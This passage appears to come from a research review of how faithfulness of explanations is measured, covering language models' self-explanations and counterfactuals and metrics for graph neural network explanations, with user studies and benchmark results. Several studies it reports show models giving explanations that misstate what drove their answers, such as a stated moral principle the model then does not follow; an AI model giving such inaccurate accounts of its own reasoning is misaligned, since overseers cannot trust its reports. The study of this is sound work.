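Written choices are not straightforward to score either, because a program has to identify the choice in each response. Rastogi's first program recorded a rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses where a separate rule could check it. In the Llama example, the answer under R2 began with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. This error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four.

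The corrected program agreed with the separate rule on all 10,038 responses. Rastogi found eight defects in total, including a search for the word "son" that also matched "person" and "Johnson". That search mislabelled 112 of the 127 complaints the program had classified as about parentage. In 15.7% of the items, the model had only ranked the rival below its choice without saying that anything was missing. Excluding these items makes one of the four significant results, the Part C comparison of R1 with R3, lose significance.

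### Inserting a reason and checking the explanation

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test that first changes the prediction and then checks the explanation. A separate, trained editing model inserts a few words into the input until the label changes. The explanation of the new label passes if it mentions at least one of those words.

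In one example, a model judged whether a description of a man in a black suit supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and answered "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, with no mention of the inserted word.

Atanasova and colleagues tested both the editor's insertions and random ones. On three datasets, the share of inputs where at least one insertion changed the label but was not mentioned in the explanation reached 37.0%, 51.9% and 59.0%. These are not general rates of unfaithfulness, because testing more insertions exposes more failures. For one model, failures appeared on 20.4% of inputs with random insertions, 27.4% with the editor's, and 37.0% when both sets were counted. The models were also versions of T5-base, which is far weaker than current systems.

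An explanation can pass this test by repeating the whole input. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* studies the trade-off between short and comprehensive explanations in 75 models, and how easily such metrics can be gamed. One of its new metrics, the phi-CCT, does not require token probabilities.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's other answers, a property they call *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

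Language models write the related questions, and people use the explanation to infer how the model would answer them. An inference is correct if it matches the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations led to correct inferences 81.1% of the time when it explained before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% both ways. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, the score fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test detects bad explanations.

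However, the test has no baseline. A reader who knew only the model's first answer might predict the others almost as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it corrects 30% of the errors, so the gain is 0.30. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares accuracy before and after the explanation, using both people and language models as judges, but doesn't normalize the gain this way.

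Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The two cases in a pair differ in at most two features. Most of the datasets contain records about people, such as medical patients. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

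These results are more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' but don't contradict them. Correct inferences in about 80% of cases are compatible with a positive gain. The later study also uses newer models, and real records instead of questions written by a language model.

Most of the gain came from reasons that any capable model could have written. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and between 88% and 95% of the gain remained across the five model families. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The part of the gain that was lost is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack.

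In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent write the edits and measure their effects by generating 30 responses to each prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

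Another AI model then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with three tools that read the target model's internal activations than with the conversation alone. One of these tools describes activations in words, but its output explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour, whereas a stated rejection at least gives researchers a cause to test. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the measured outcomes, and these models became better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including in settings unlike the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results.

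### Counterfactuals written by the model itself

A model can also write the whole edit. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) say that a self-written counterfactual should change the model's prediction and be as small as possible. They used simple prediction tasks, such as judging from a house's size and number of rooms whether it costs more than $1.5 million. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run the model on all of them and find the smallest edit that changed its prediction.

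When asked for a counterfactual, seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, usually edited the input enough to change their prediction, but the edits were larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. Only 2.9% of all counterfactuals were minimal. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, this rose to 14.9%, but most edits were now too small to change the prediction. On the income task, the share that changed it fell from 97.1% to 36.3%.

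Inconsistent predictions explain few of the failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole problem either, because o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. None of 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning contained an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's own edits to a text changed the label it gave, using ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the average rate rose from 4.2% for the smallest Llama model to 89.3% for the largest. Across all the tests, each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. They call this rate faithfulness, which is generous, because a model that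 can convincingly turn a bad review into a good one will change the label given by almost any competent classifier, whether or not it can identify how it made its own decision.

They also asked models to list the important words before editing them, and write that this lowered faithfulness. Averaged over twenty combinations of model and dataset, the method changed 62.9% of labels, less than the 65.4% for edits written in the same conversation as the original answer but slightly more than the 61.8% for a plain request. Listing the words first made the edits overlap more with the words people considered important, so the explanations looked better with little change in how often they changed the label. *Mind the Gap* likewise found that the counterfactuals a model writes for itself don't always change its prediction.

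*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) extends such *self-consistency checks* to other kinds of explanation. A model can list the words that matter or mask them, and the evaluator runs the model on the altered text to check whether its answer agrees with the explanation. The results depended heavily on the model and dataset. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues used this approach alongside another faithfulness metric and found that the two can disagree substantially about which explanations are faithful.

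*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* says there is no reason to trust free-form explanations that self-consistency checks can't evaluate. A rejection that names a missing fact can be checked, however, because a tester can add that fact to the prompt and see whether the model switches to the alternative. Even if it does, the test doesn't show what caused the switch inside the model. Rastogi, citing *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), calls such a switch "output consistency" and notes that several mechanisms could produce it.

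### Computing μ for a written explanation

To compute μ, an evaluator needs two inputs on which to run the model, and not every test supplies them.

| Test | Who writes the edit | What counts as success | Inputs μ could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi | the experimenter, following the model's complaint | the model switches more often than after an irrelevant edit | the full input, with and without the missing fact |
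| Atanasova and colleagues | a trained editing model | the explanation mentions the inserted words | the full input, with and without those words |
| Chen and colleagues | language models | people correctly infer the model's answer | none |
| Mayne, Kang and colleagues | nobody, as the cases come from datasets | the explanation improves predictions | none |
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | the model itself | the prediction changes after a minimal edit | the full input and the rewritten input |

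The tests of predictability don't fit μ because they give the explanation to an observer instead of using it to determine a particular edit. In Rastogi's experiment, the counterfactual is the input with the missing fact added. There is no obvious factual explanation, because the reason refers to something absent from the input, so there is nothing to keep. The evaluator can use the full input instead, though this leaves the factual half untested. The distance can be measured as one inserted sentence. Counting words instead would change little, because the irrelevant sentences have similar lengths.

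In the Llama example, grouping all the options except *The Hole in the Wall* gives a μ of 0.009 for the missing fact and 0.018 for the irrelevant sentence. By this calculation, the irrelevant sentence is the better counterfactual, although adding it didn't change the model's written choice. Keeping the six options separate could change the ranking. Subtracting the irrelevant sentence's μ from the missing fact's would correct for the effect of adding any text, and here the result is about −0.009.

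Written choices don't solve the problem, because with greedy decoding the model always gives the same answer. That answer has a probability of one and every other answer has a probability of zero, so a switch to another answer produces an infinite divergence. The evaluator could instead generate many responses, as Karvonen and colleagues did. For the random number function, a fall from 26 errors in 30 responses to 1 gives a μ of 4.37 if renaming the parameters counts as one edit. With 2 errors instead of 1, μ would be 3.61, and with none it would be infinite, so 30 responses are too few for a stable score.

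A second test by Atanasova and colleagues comes closer to providing a factual explanation. It builds a new input from the reasons in the written explanation and checks whether the model gives the same label. In one case, the model's label was "neutral", and its explanation was that people who are talking may not be having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model gave the label "entailment". An evaluator could compute ν for this short input and then edit the input to obtain a counterfactual. But on one dataset of sentence pairs, Atanasova and colleagues could build such inputs for at most 45% of cases, and the short sentences may be unlike the model's usual inputs.

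Self-written counterfactuals for tabular data are the easiest case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues use *Gower's distance*, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The made-up example below has an original probability of 0.90 and uses the full input as the factual explanation.

| Self-written counterfactual | Gower's distance | Probability of the original label | Does the label change? | μ |
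|---|---|---|---|---|
| the smallest edit that works | 0.05 | 0.45 | yes | 21.6 |
| a smaller edit that falls short | 0.03 | 0.60 | no | 17.9 |
| extreme values for every feature | 0.60 | 0.01 | yes | 10.1 |

μ correctly prefers the smallest working edit to the extreme one. But it also ranks the failed edit above the extreme one, even though the model presented that edit as something that would change its decision, and it did not.

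## How human judgements compare with the scores

Liu and colleagues cite a user study to justify searching for explanations that score well on both ν and μ. Participants were most willing to accept such explanations.

### The original user study

The researchers chose five papers from Cora and built two explanations of the GNN's prediction for each, one with a high ν and one with a low ν. Each explanation came with two counterfactuals, one with a higher μ than the other, in random order. For each explanation, participants saw four graphs: the full graph around the paper, the explanation and the two counterfactuals. A histogram next to each graph showed the probabilities that the GNN gave to the seven topics.

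All the participants had used Google Scholar. Liu and colleagues told them they were evaluating a graph-based search engine and did not mention the two scores. After two practice cases, participants answered four questions about each explanation on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | What it asks | Related score |
|---|---|---|
| a | how well the explanation reproduces the original prediction | ν |
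| b | how important the part removed in one counterfactual was to the explanation's prediction | μ |
| c | the same for the other counterfactual | μ |
| d | how far the participant would accept the explanation's probabilities in place of the original ones | none directly |

Liu and colleagues excluded the responses of one participant who gave the same answer to every question. That left ten people with ten cases each, or 100 ratings per question.

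Acceptance (question d) was much lower for explanations with a low ν (t = −6.4). If the test compared two groups of 50 ratings, this is a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. An analysis of variance also found a strong interaction between ν and μ (p < 0.00001), so the effect of one score on acceptance depended on the other. Acceptance was highest when both scores were high. When ν was low, acceptance was mixed, whatever the value of μ. Participants also rated removals with a high μ as more important causes than those with a low μ (p < 0.01), whether ν was high or low.

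The small number of papers is a bigger weakness than the small number of participants. A simple sign test would give p = 0.002 if all ten participants preferred the high-ν explanations, but only p = 0.06 if the high-ν explanation was preferred for all five papers. More ratings of the same five papers can't show whether the result holds for other papers, let alone for molecules or social networks. The study also doesn't report which values of ν and μ counted as high or low, so it offers no threshold for a good score.

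The interaction is harder to interpret. Participants saw a high-μ and a low-μ counterfactual with every explanation but gave only one acceptance rating, and question d doesn't mention the counterfactuals. The paper doesn't explain how the analysis assigned that rating to a high or low μ. This problem doesn't arise for questions b and c, because each concerns one counterfactual. The evidence that people notice differences in μ is therefore better than the evidence that μ affects acceptance.

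### Reading the answers from the histograms

The participants' ratings may largely restate the scores, because the histograms display the same probabilities from which ν and μ are calculated. Suppose the original probability of "databases" is 0.90 and the explanation gives 0.30. A participant can see that the bars don't match and give a low answer to question a without looking at the graph. The same comparison answers question d, which asks whether 0.30 is acceptable in place of 0.90. For questions b and c, the participant can compare the explanation's histogram with the counterfactual's.

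Liu and colleagues call an explanation *simulatable* if it is small and has a high ν, but they didn't ask participants to simulate the model. In a *forward simulation* test, people use an explanation to predict the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, withheld the output during such a test so that participants couldn't read off the answer. Hiding the explanation's histogram and asking participants to predict the topic would have shown whether explanations with a high ν help people simulate the model.

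### Quick screening and slower reasoning

The user study was designed around the distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, effortful thinking (System 2), popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Liu and colleagues suggest that people first check quickly whether an explanation makes sense of the prediction, and make the effort to reason about the counterfactual only if it does. This would explain why a high μ does little to improve people's judgement of an explanation with a low ν.

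The study reports neither response times nor the order in which participants looked at the graphs. Participants also had to answer the questions about both counterfactuals before giving their acceptance rating, even if they had already dismissed the explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute participants' acceptance of some low-ν explanations to in-depth analysis, but they didn't measure effort either.

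An interaction can also arise if people make both judgements at once. Suppose they rate the match and the cause from 0 to 1 and multiply the two ratings. Raising the cause from 0.2 to 0.8 then increases acceptance by 0.54 if the match is 0.9, but by only 0.12 if the match is 0.2. This could produce the pattern that Liu and colleagues found.

Counterfactual thinking isn't always slow, either. Byrne's review of her research on the imagination, *Imaginative Thought* (2026), describes experiments in which people rated immoral acts at around 5 to 10 on a 100-point scale of acceptability. After imagining circumstances that would make the acts acceptable, they rated them at around 45 to 50. The ratings rose even when people had only 20 seconds to read about an act and imagine such circumstances. Judging a GNN's explanation may take longer, but that has to be measured. An experimenter could record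 response times, or show the counterfactuals only to participants who ask for them.

### Automated metrics and user ratings

Larger studies have compared other counterfactual metrics with human ratings, but none includes μ. For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom is poisonous, a person's level of obesity, or whether a patient has heart disease. Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Because the five ratings were closely related, Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

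They compared this score with seven automated metrics:

- **Sparsity:** the number of features changed.
- **Proximity:** the total size of the changes.
- **Closeness:** the distance to the nearest training examples.
- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- **Oracle score:** the probability that the explained model gives the new class, multiplied by the probability from a second model.
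- **Trust score:** how much closer the counterfactual is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.
- **Completeness:** the share of the most important features' total importance that belongs to the changed features.

Sparsity and proximity are the kinds of distance that could serve as the divisor in μ.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at r = 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. However, pooling the datasets may hide some relationships. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with detail, satisfaction and overall quality, with coefficients from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, by contrast, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings, with coefficients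 from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom data. But their rating scale ran from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the analysis used the raw numbers, higher numbers are worse ratings, and the mushroom result means that people preferred larger changes. The positive correlation for the trust score would also mean that people tended to give worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores. Reversing the scale wouldn't change the size of the correlations, so the finding that most of the metrics are poor predictors of ratings across datasets doesn't depend on the scale's direction.

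Liedeker and colleagues tested how well all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics predicted ratings, using five types of statistical model. On average, every type did worse than always guessing the average rating. They measured this by R² on counterfactuals left out of the fitting, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than that guess. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five types.

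The satisfaction ratings for heart disease illustrate the results. Random forests had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics, but the average was only 0.07. The best R² was 0.33, with three metrics. Beyond three, the best R² fell as the number of metrics rose. Even 0.33 is probably optimistic, since it is the highest of 127 attempts.

The extra metrics may still contain useful information. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, a model with seven inputs can easily fit noise. Within one dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least 0.5. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, and noisy ratings are hard for any metric to predict. The results are good evidence that these metrics can't replace a user study, but they don't rule out moderate relationships. They also can't show whether people care about validity, because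 every counterfactual in the study was valid.

### The CounterEval ratings

Human ratings predict each other much better. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, created CounterEval, a dataset of 30 counterfactual scenarios rated by 206 people, ten of whom they later excluded. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. The counterfactual is that she would earn more than average if she had a bachelor's degree.

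Participants rated every scenario on overall satisfaction and seven other criteria, including feasibility, completeness and fairness, which took them 42 minutes on average. Nearly all the criteria correlated with each other, which suggests that people's general impression of an explanation influences every rating.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) used the other seven ratings to predict satisfaction. A linear model had an R² of 0.76, and averaged 0.72 on scenarios left out of the fitting. Feasibility and trust mattered most. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point on either raised predicted satisfaction by about 0.36 points, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Without feasibility and trust, R² fell to 0.58.

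This is consistent with the poor results for automated metrics. The predictors in CounterEval were ratings from the same people who rated satisfaction, on the same scenarios, so a favourable general impression would raise both. An evaluator would have to ask people to rate a new explanation before using this model on it.

The trust ratings measured participants' belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome, which is close to a guess about validity. An evaluator can check validity by running the model, but the participants could not. Their satisfaction was correlated with this belief. Domnich and colleagues also edited some of the algorithm-generated scenarios to obtain a wider range of quality.

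They also trained language models to predict whether the average ratings were low, medium or high. Llama 3 70B was right 81% of the time on six scenarios it had not seen in training. It had only the text of each scenario and the definition of the criterion, with no access to a model whose decision the scenario might explain. If a program can predict the ratings this well from the wording alone, they can contain little information about what such a model relies on.

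### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) gives an argument for separating plausibility from faithfulness. If two systems produce the same decision and explanation but reach the decision in different ways, people who see only the decision and explanation have no reason to rate them differently, yet the explanation may be faithful to only one of the systems. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise hold that human judgement measures plausibility. The histograms that Liu and colleagues showed participants did give them some information about the model, but only because the experimenters had already run it. The participants could not have told if the histograms had been invented.

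People do poorly when they have to work out for themselves which parts of a model's text affect what it writes later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied the text that language models write before answering a maths problem. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty people had to pick, from four sentences, the one whose deletion changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time. Taking longer over a question didn't improve accuracy.

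People may also feel they understand a model when the explanation is wrong. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the line had a peak or a valley. A highlight was supposed to mark that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly overlapped it. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

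| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the two groups with the worst explanations had learned almost nothing, but more than a third of each group said they understood how the AI worked. When the explanations were fully correct, ratings had weak to moderate correlations with accuracy, from 0.28 to 0.43. At lower levels of correctness, where an evaluator most needs a warning, most of these correlations were close to zero.

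A faithful explanation doesn't ensure understanding. Even with a perfectly placed highlight, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, and only 12 of those could describe the rule. To know whether an explanation helps people, an evaluator has to test what they can do with it.

The result also depends on the task. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared two ways of explaining an app's judgement that someone was under the alcohol limit for driving. The causal explanation was that the person drank on a full stomach, and the counterfactual was that drinking on an empty stomach would have put them over the limit. In an experiment with 177 people, which also covered a chemical safety app, participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted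 the app's decisions no better with them. In a second experiment, counterfactuals improved the accuracy of people's own decisions more than causal explanations did.

People's approval of an explanation is direct evidence about other qualities, such as whether they find it clear and whether they are likely to reject it. For this reason, the user study by Liu and colleagues supports showing people explanations with a high ν, at least when the probabilities are visible. The person affected may be the best judge of whether a change is feasible. A model's output can show that a degree would change its prediction, but the woman in the CounterEval scenario would know better whether she could get one.

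## Checking the metrics against explanations known to be right or wrong

Researchers test metrics on cases where they already know something about the right answer, because approval ratings can't show whether a metric tracks faithfulness. They can plant a cause in artificial data and check whether explanations that include it score higher. They can also compare the scores of real and random explanations, or alter the model and check whether the scores change.

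### Planted causes

In the artificial dataset Tree-Cycles, a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a cycle that the experimenters attached to a tree. The cycle is therefore the correct explanation of the label, but a trained model may rely on something else, such as how many links the node has. An explanation that revealed this would be faithful to the model but would count as wrong when compared with the cycle.

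With real data, researchers can disagree even about which features determine the correct label. Earlier researchers had assumed that both nitro and amino groups made molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset mutagenic. Tan and colleagues argue that amino groups have very little influence in this data, and accept only nitrobenzene as a cause. To create Mutag₀, a subset in which nitrobenzene determines the label, they had to leave out 1,953 mutagenic molecules without it and 83 non-mutagenic molecules with it, nearly half of the dataset.

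In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to any reference that stays the same when the model changes. For example, evaluators often check whether an image explanation highlights the "correct" region, regardless of whether the model used it. Rawal and colleagues propose measuring how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output on real data. This needs no planted answer or altered inputs, but a feature can predict the output without the model using it. In the earlier loan example, the job title would score well even though the model uses only the salary.

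There is some evidence that models trained on the same data rely on different things. In *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), Kosan, Verma and colleagues measured the overlap between explanations as the number of links they share divided by the number that appear in either. On Mutagenicity, explanations from a method called RCExplainer had an overlap of 0.71 to 0.75 when only the method's random seed changed, and 0.46 to 0.56 when the GNN design changed. For GNNExplainer, the ranges were 0.46 to 0.47 and 0.42 to 0.43, so most of its variation comes from the method itself. They also deleted the explanations from the data and retrained the GNN, which could often still predict the labels, so a model often has other evidence to use.

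### How closely F_NS follows the planted causes

Tan and colleagues checked F_NS, their combined score for necessity and sufficiency, on three datasets with known causes. They ranked four explanation methods by F_NS and by F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected links that belong to the cause) and recall (the share of the cause's links that the method selected).

| Method | BA-Shapes: F1 | BA-Shapes: F_NS | Tree-Cycles: F1 | Tree-Cycles: F_NS | Mutag₀: F1 | Mutag₀: F_NS |
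|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 66.6% | 72.1% | 75.7% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 98.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 60.1% | 55.9% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 68.9% | 82.7% |
| Gem | 64.2% | 56.5% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 56.8% | 53.2% | 59.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 13.9% |

The two rankings are identical on all three datasets, so *Kendall's τ* is 1.00 for each. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

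When Tan and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy instead of F1, τ was still 1.00 on Tree-Cycles but 0.66 on the other two datasets. Four methods form only six pairs, so the drop on each of those two datasets comes from a single pair in the opposite order. Accuracy is also a poor reference when the cause is small. *Zorro* (2021) gives the example of a house-shaped group of five nodes among 100 others. An explanation that selects nothing classifies 100 of the 105 nodes correctly, an accuracy of 95%. All four methods scored between 94% and 97% on BA-Shapes.

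CF² ranked first by F_NS on every dataset, but it is optimised for the conditions that F_NS measures, so the other three methods provide better evidence. By F1, Gem ranked second on BA-Shapes, last on Tree-Cycles and third on Mutag₀, and F_NS gave it the same rank each time. Random orderings of the three methods would match F1 on all three datasets with a probability of 1 in 216. But some of the margins are tiny, such as Gem's lead of about half a point over GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. The check also compares averages for whole methods, so it doesn't show that the tests can identify whether an individual explanation is correct.

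How the methods rank also depends on their settings. CF² has a weight that balances sufficiency against necessity. Tan and colleagues set it slightly in favour of sufficiency, while Kosan and colleagues made the search purely counterfactual. In their tests on Tree-Cycles, all the links that CF-GNNExplainer deleted belonged to the planted cycle, compared with 75% for CF². On Tree-Grid, the figures were 93% and 14%. These figures measure only precision, which favours methods that select few links.

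### Comparisons with random explanations

A score means little without a random explanation's score for comparison. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested graph neural networks that return an explanation with every prediction. They compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. Their main measure of sufficiency, unfaithfulness, is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original prediction and the prediction on the explanation alone. Their Fidelity+ and Fidelity− measure changes in whether the predicted label is correct.

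| Network and dataset | Unfaithfulness (lower is better): explanation, random | Fidelity− (lower is better): explanation, random | Fidelity+ (higher is better): explanation, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISST, BBBP | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.20 |
| PIGNN+P, Ba2Motif | 0.50, 0.42 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.50 |
| PIGNN+T, Ba2Motif | 0.03, 0.08 | 0.21, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.56 |
| ProtGNN, MUTAG | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.10, 0.18 | 0.34, 0.20 |

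PIGNN+P classified every test graph in Ba2Motif correctly, yet its explanations did worse than random ones on all three measures. ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both got a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, probably because the network's probabilities barely changed whatever its input. In such a case, ν and μ would both be close to zero for every explanation. Reporting both helps because an evaluator who sees a good ν with a μ of zero would know that the match may be meaningless.

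Liu and colleagues included a random baseline for μ, using explanations built from randomly weighted links. On six of the nine datasets, these explanations had a higher average relevance than those from both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which trains a neural network to select links. On Cora, the averages were 0.240 for random links, 0.225 for GNNExplainer and 0.217 for PGExplainer.

These two methods may really have been no better than random on these networks. Papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so a randomly chosen citation is often real evidence for the label. Alternatively, μ may fail to reward good explanations. The baseline also wasn't wholly random, because Liu and colleagues generated its counterfactuals by trying different subgraphs, as they did for their own method. All nine datasets are real networks with no planted cause, so we can't tell from the results which interpretation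 is right.

### Altering the model

An explanation that describes how a model reaches its predictions should change when the model does. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test for image explanations in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Liu and colleagues adapted the test to graphs and call passing it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

In the tests described earlier, Liu and colleagues altered the weights of the GNN's last layer or added a message to the classified node. Altering the weights changed GNN-MOExp's explanations little unless the predicted class also changed. Adding a message had more effect, even when the class stayed the same. The explanations then changed most if the message was unrelated to the predicted class, and less if it strongly supported or opposed that class. They suspect that the new link entered the explanation when the message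 was unrelated, and that other messages cancelled the added one when it opposed the class.

These experiments test the search algorithm, not μ. They measure how many nodes in an explanation change, which doesn't show whether correct explanations have a higher μ than incorrect ones. Even a search for the *lowest* absolute value of μ could pass these tests.

Liu and colleagues also constructed a case where a gradient-based explanation changes although the prediction doesn't. A one-layer GNN adds up messages from four neighbours. Neighbours 1 and 2 support the label, while neighbours 3 and 4 send opposite messages that cancel. If the messages from 3 and 4 are rotated so that neighbour 3 strongly supports the label and neighbour 4 equally opposes it, the sum stays the same, but the gradient method now selects neighbour 3. GNN-MOExp still selects neighbours 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues count this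 as a failure of the gradient method, but that is debatable, because removing only neighbour 3 after the rotation would leave neighbour 4's message uncancelled, so neighbour 3 matters to the prediction.

### Explanations known to be wrong

Evaluators also need to know whether a metric catches bad explanations. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier validations compared metrics with planted causes or with increasingly random explanations, but never used explanations known to be unfaithful. They built such explanations with self-explaining GNNs in which a selector picks part of the graph and a classifier receives only that part.

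In the artificial dataset RBGV, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can count the red and blue nodes internally, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the label from the colour of the node it receives. This model is perfectly accurate, but its explanation is always the green or the violet node, which can't be the reason for the label because both appear in every graph.

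Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of GNN to behave this way. On the other datasets, the planted explanations included background pixels in images of digits and punctuation in film reviews. The models were usually about as accurate as normally trained ones, or more accurate. The table shows the percentage of these wrong explanations that each of four metrics rejected (ideally 100%) for one type of GNN, SMGNN.

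| Dataset | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, coloured nodes | 20 | 12 | 0 | 48 |
| MNISTsp, images of digits | 58 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG, molecules | 5 | 59 | 72 | 96 |
| SST2P, film reviews | 44 | 8 | 4 | 54 |

Their own metric, EST, tests sufficiency using a wider range of alterations. Of these four metrics, it rejected the most wrong explanations on every dataset, but it still missed about half on two datasets. A sufficiency test can fail on the graphs with coloured nodes. If an evaluator keeps only the green node of a negative graph, the selector counts zero red and zero blue nodes. It treats a tie as negative and selects green again, so the label stays the same and the explanation passes.

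A metric that rejected everything would score 100% in this table, so a high rejection rate is useful only if the metric also accepts correct explanations. Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to return explanations very close to the ones people consider correct, even though the models relied on other attributes. So matching a planted cause does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Why faithfulness measures disagree

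*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing measures share one template, in which the evaluator chooses how to alter the input and how to measure the change in the output. These choices can change how explanation methods rank, and some popular measures ignore how many irrelevant elements an explanation contains.

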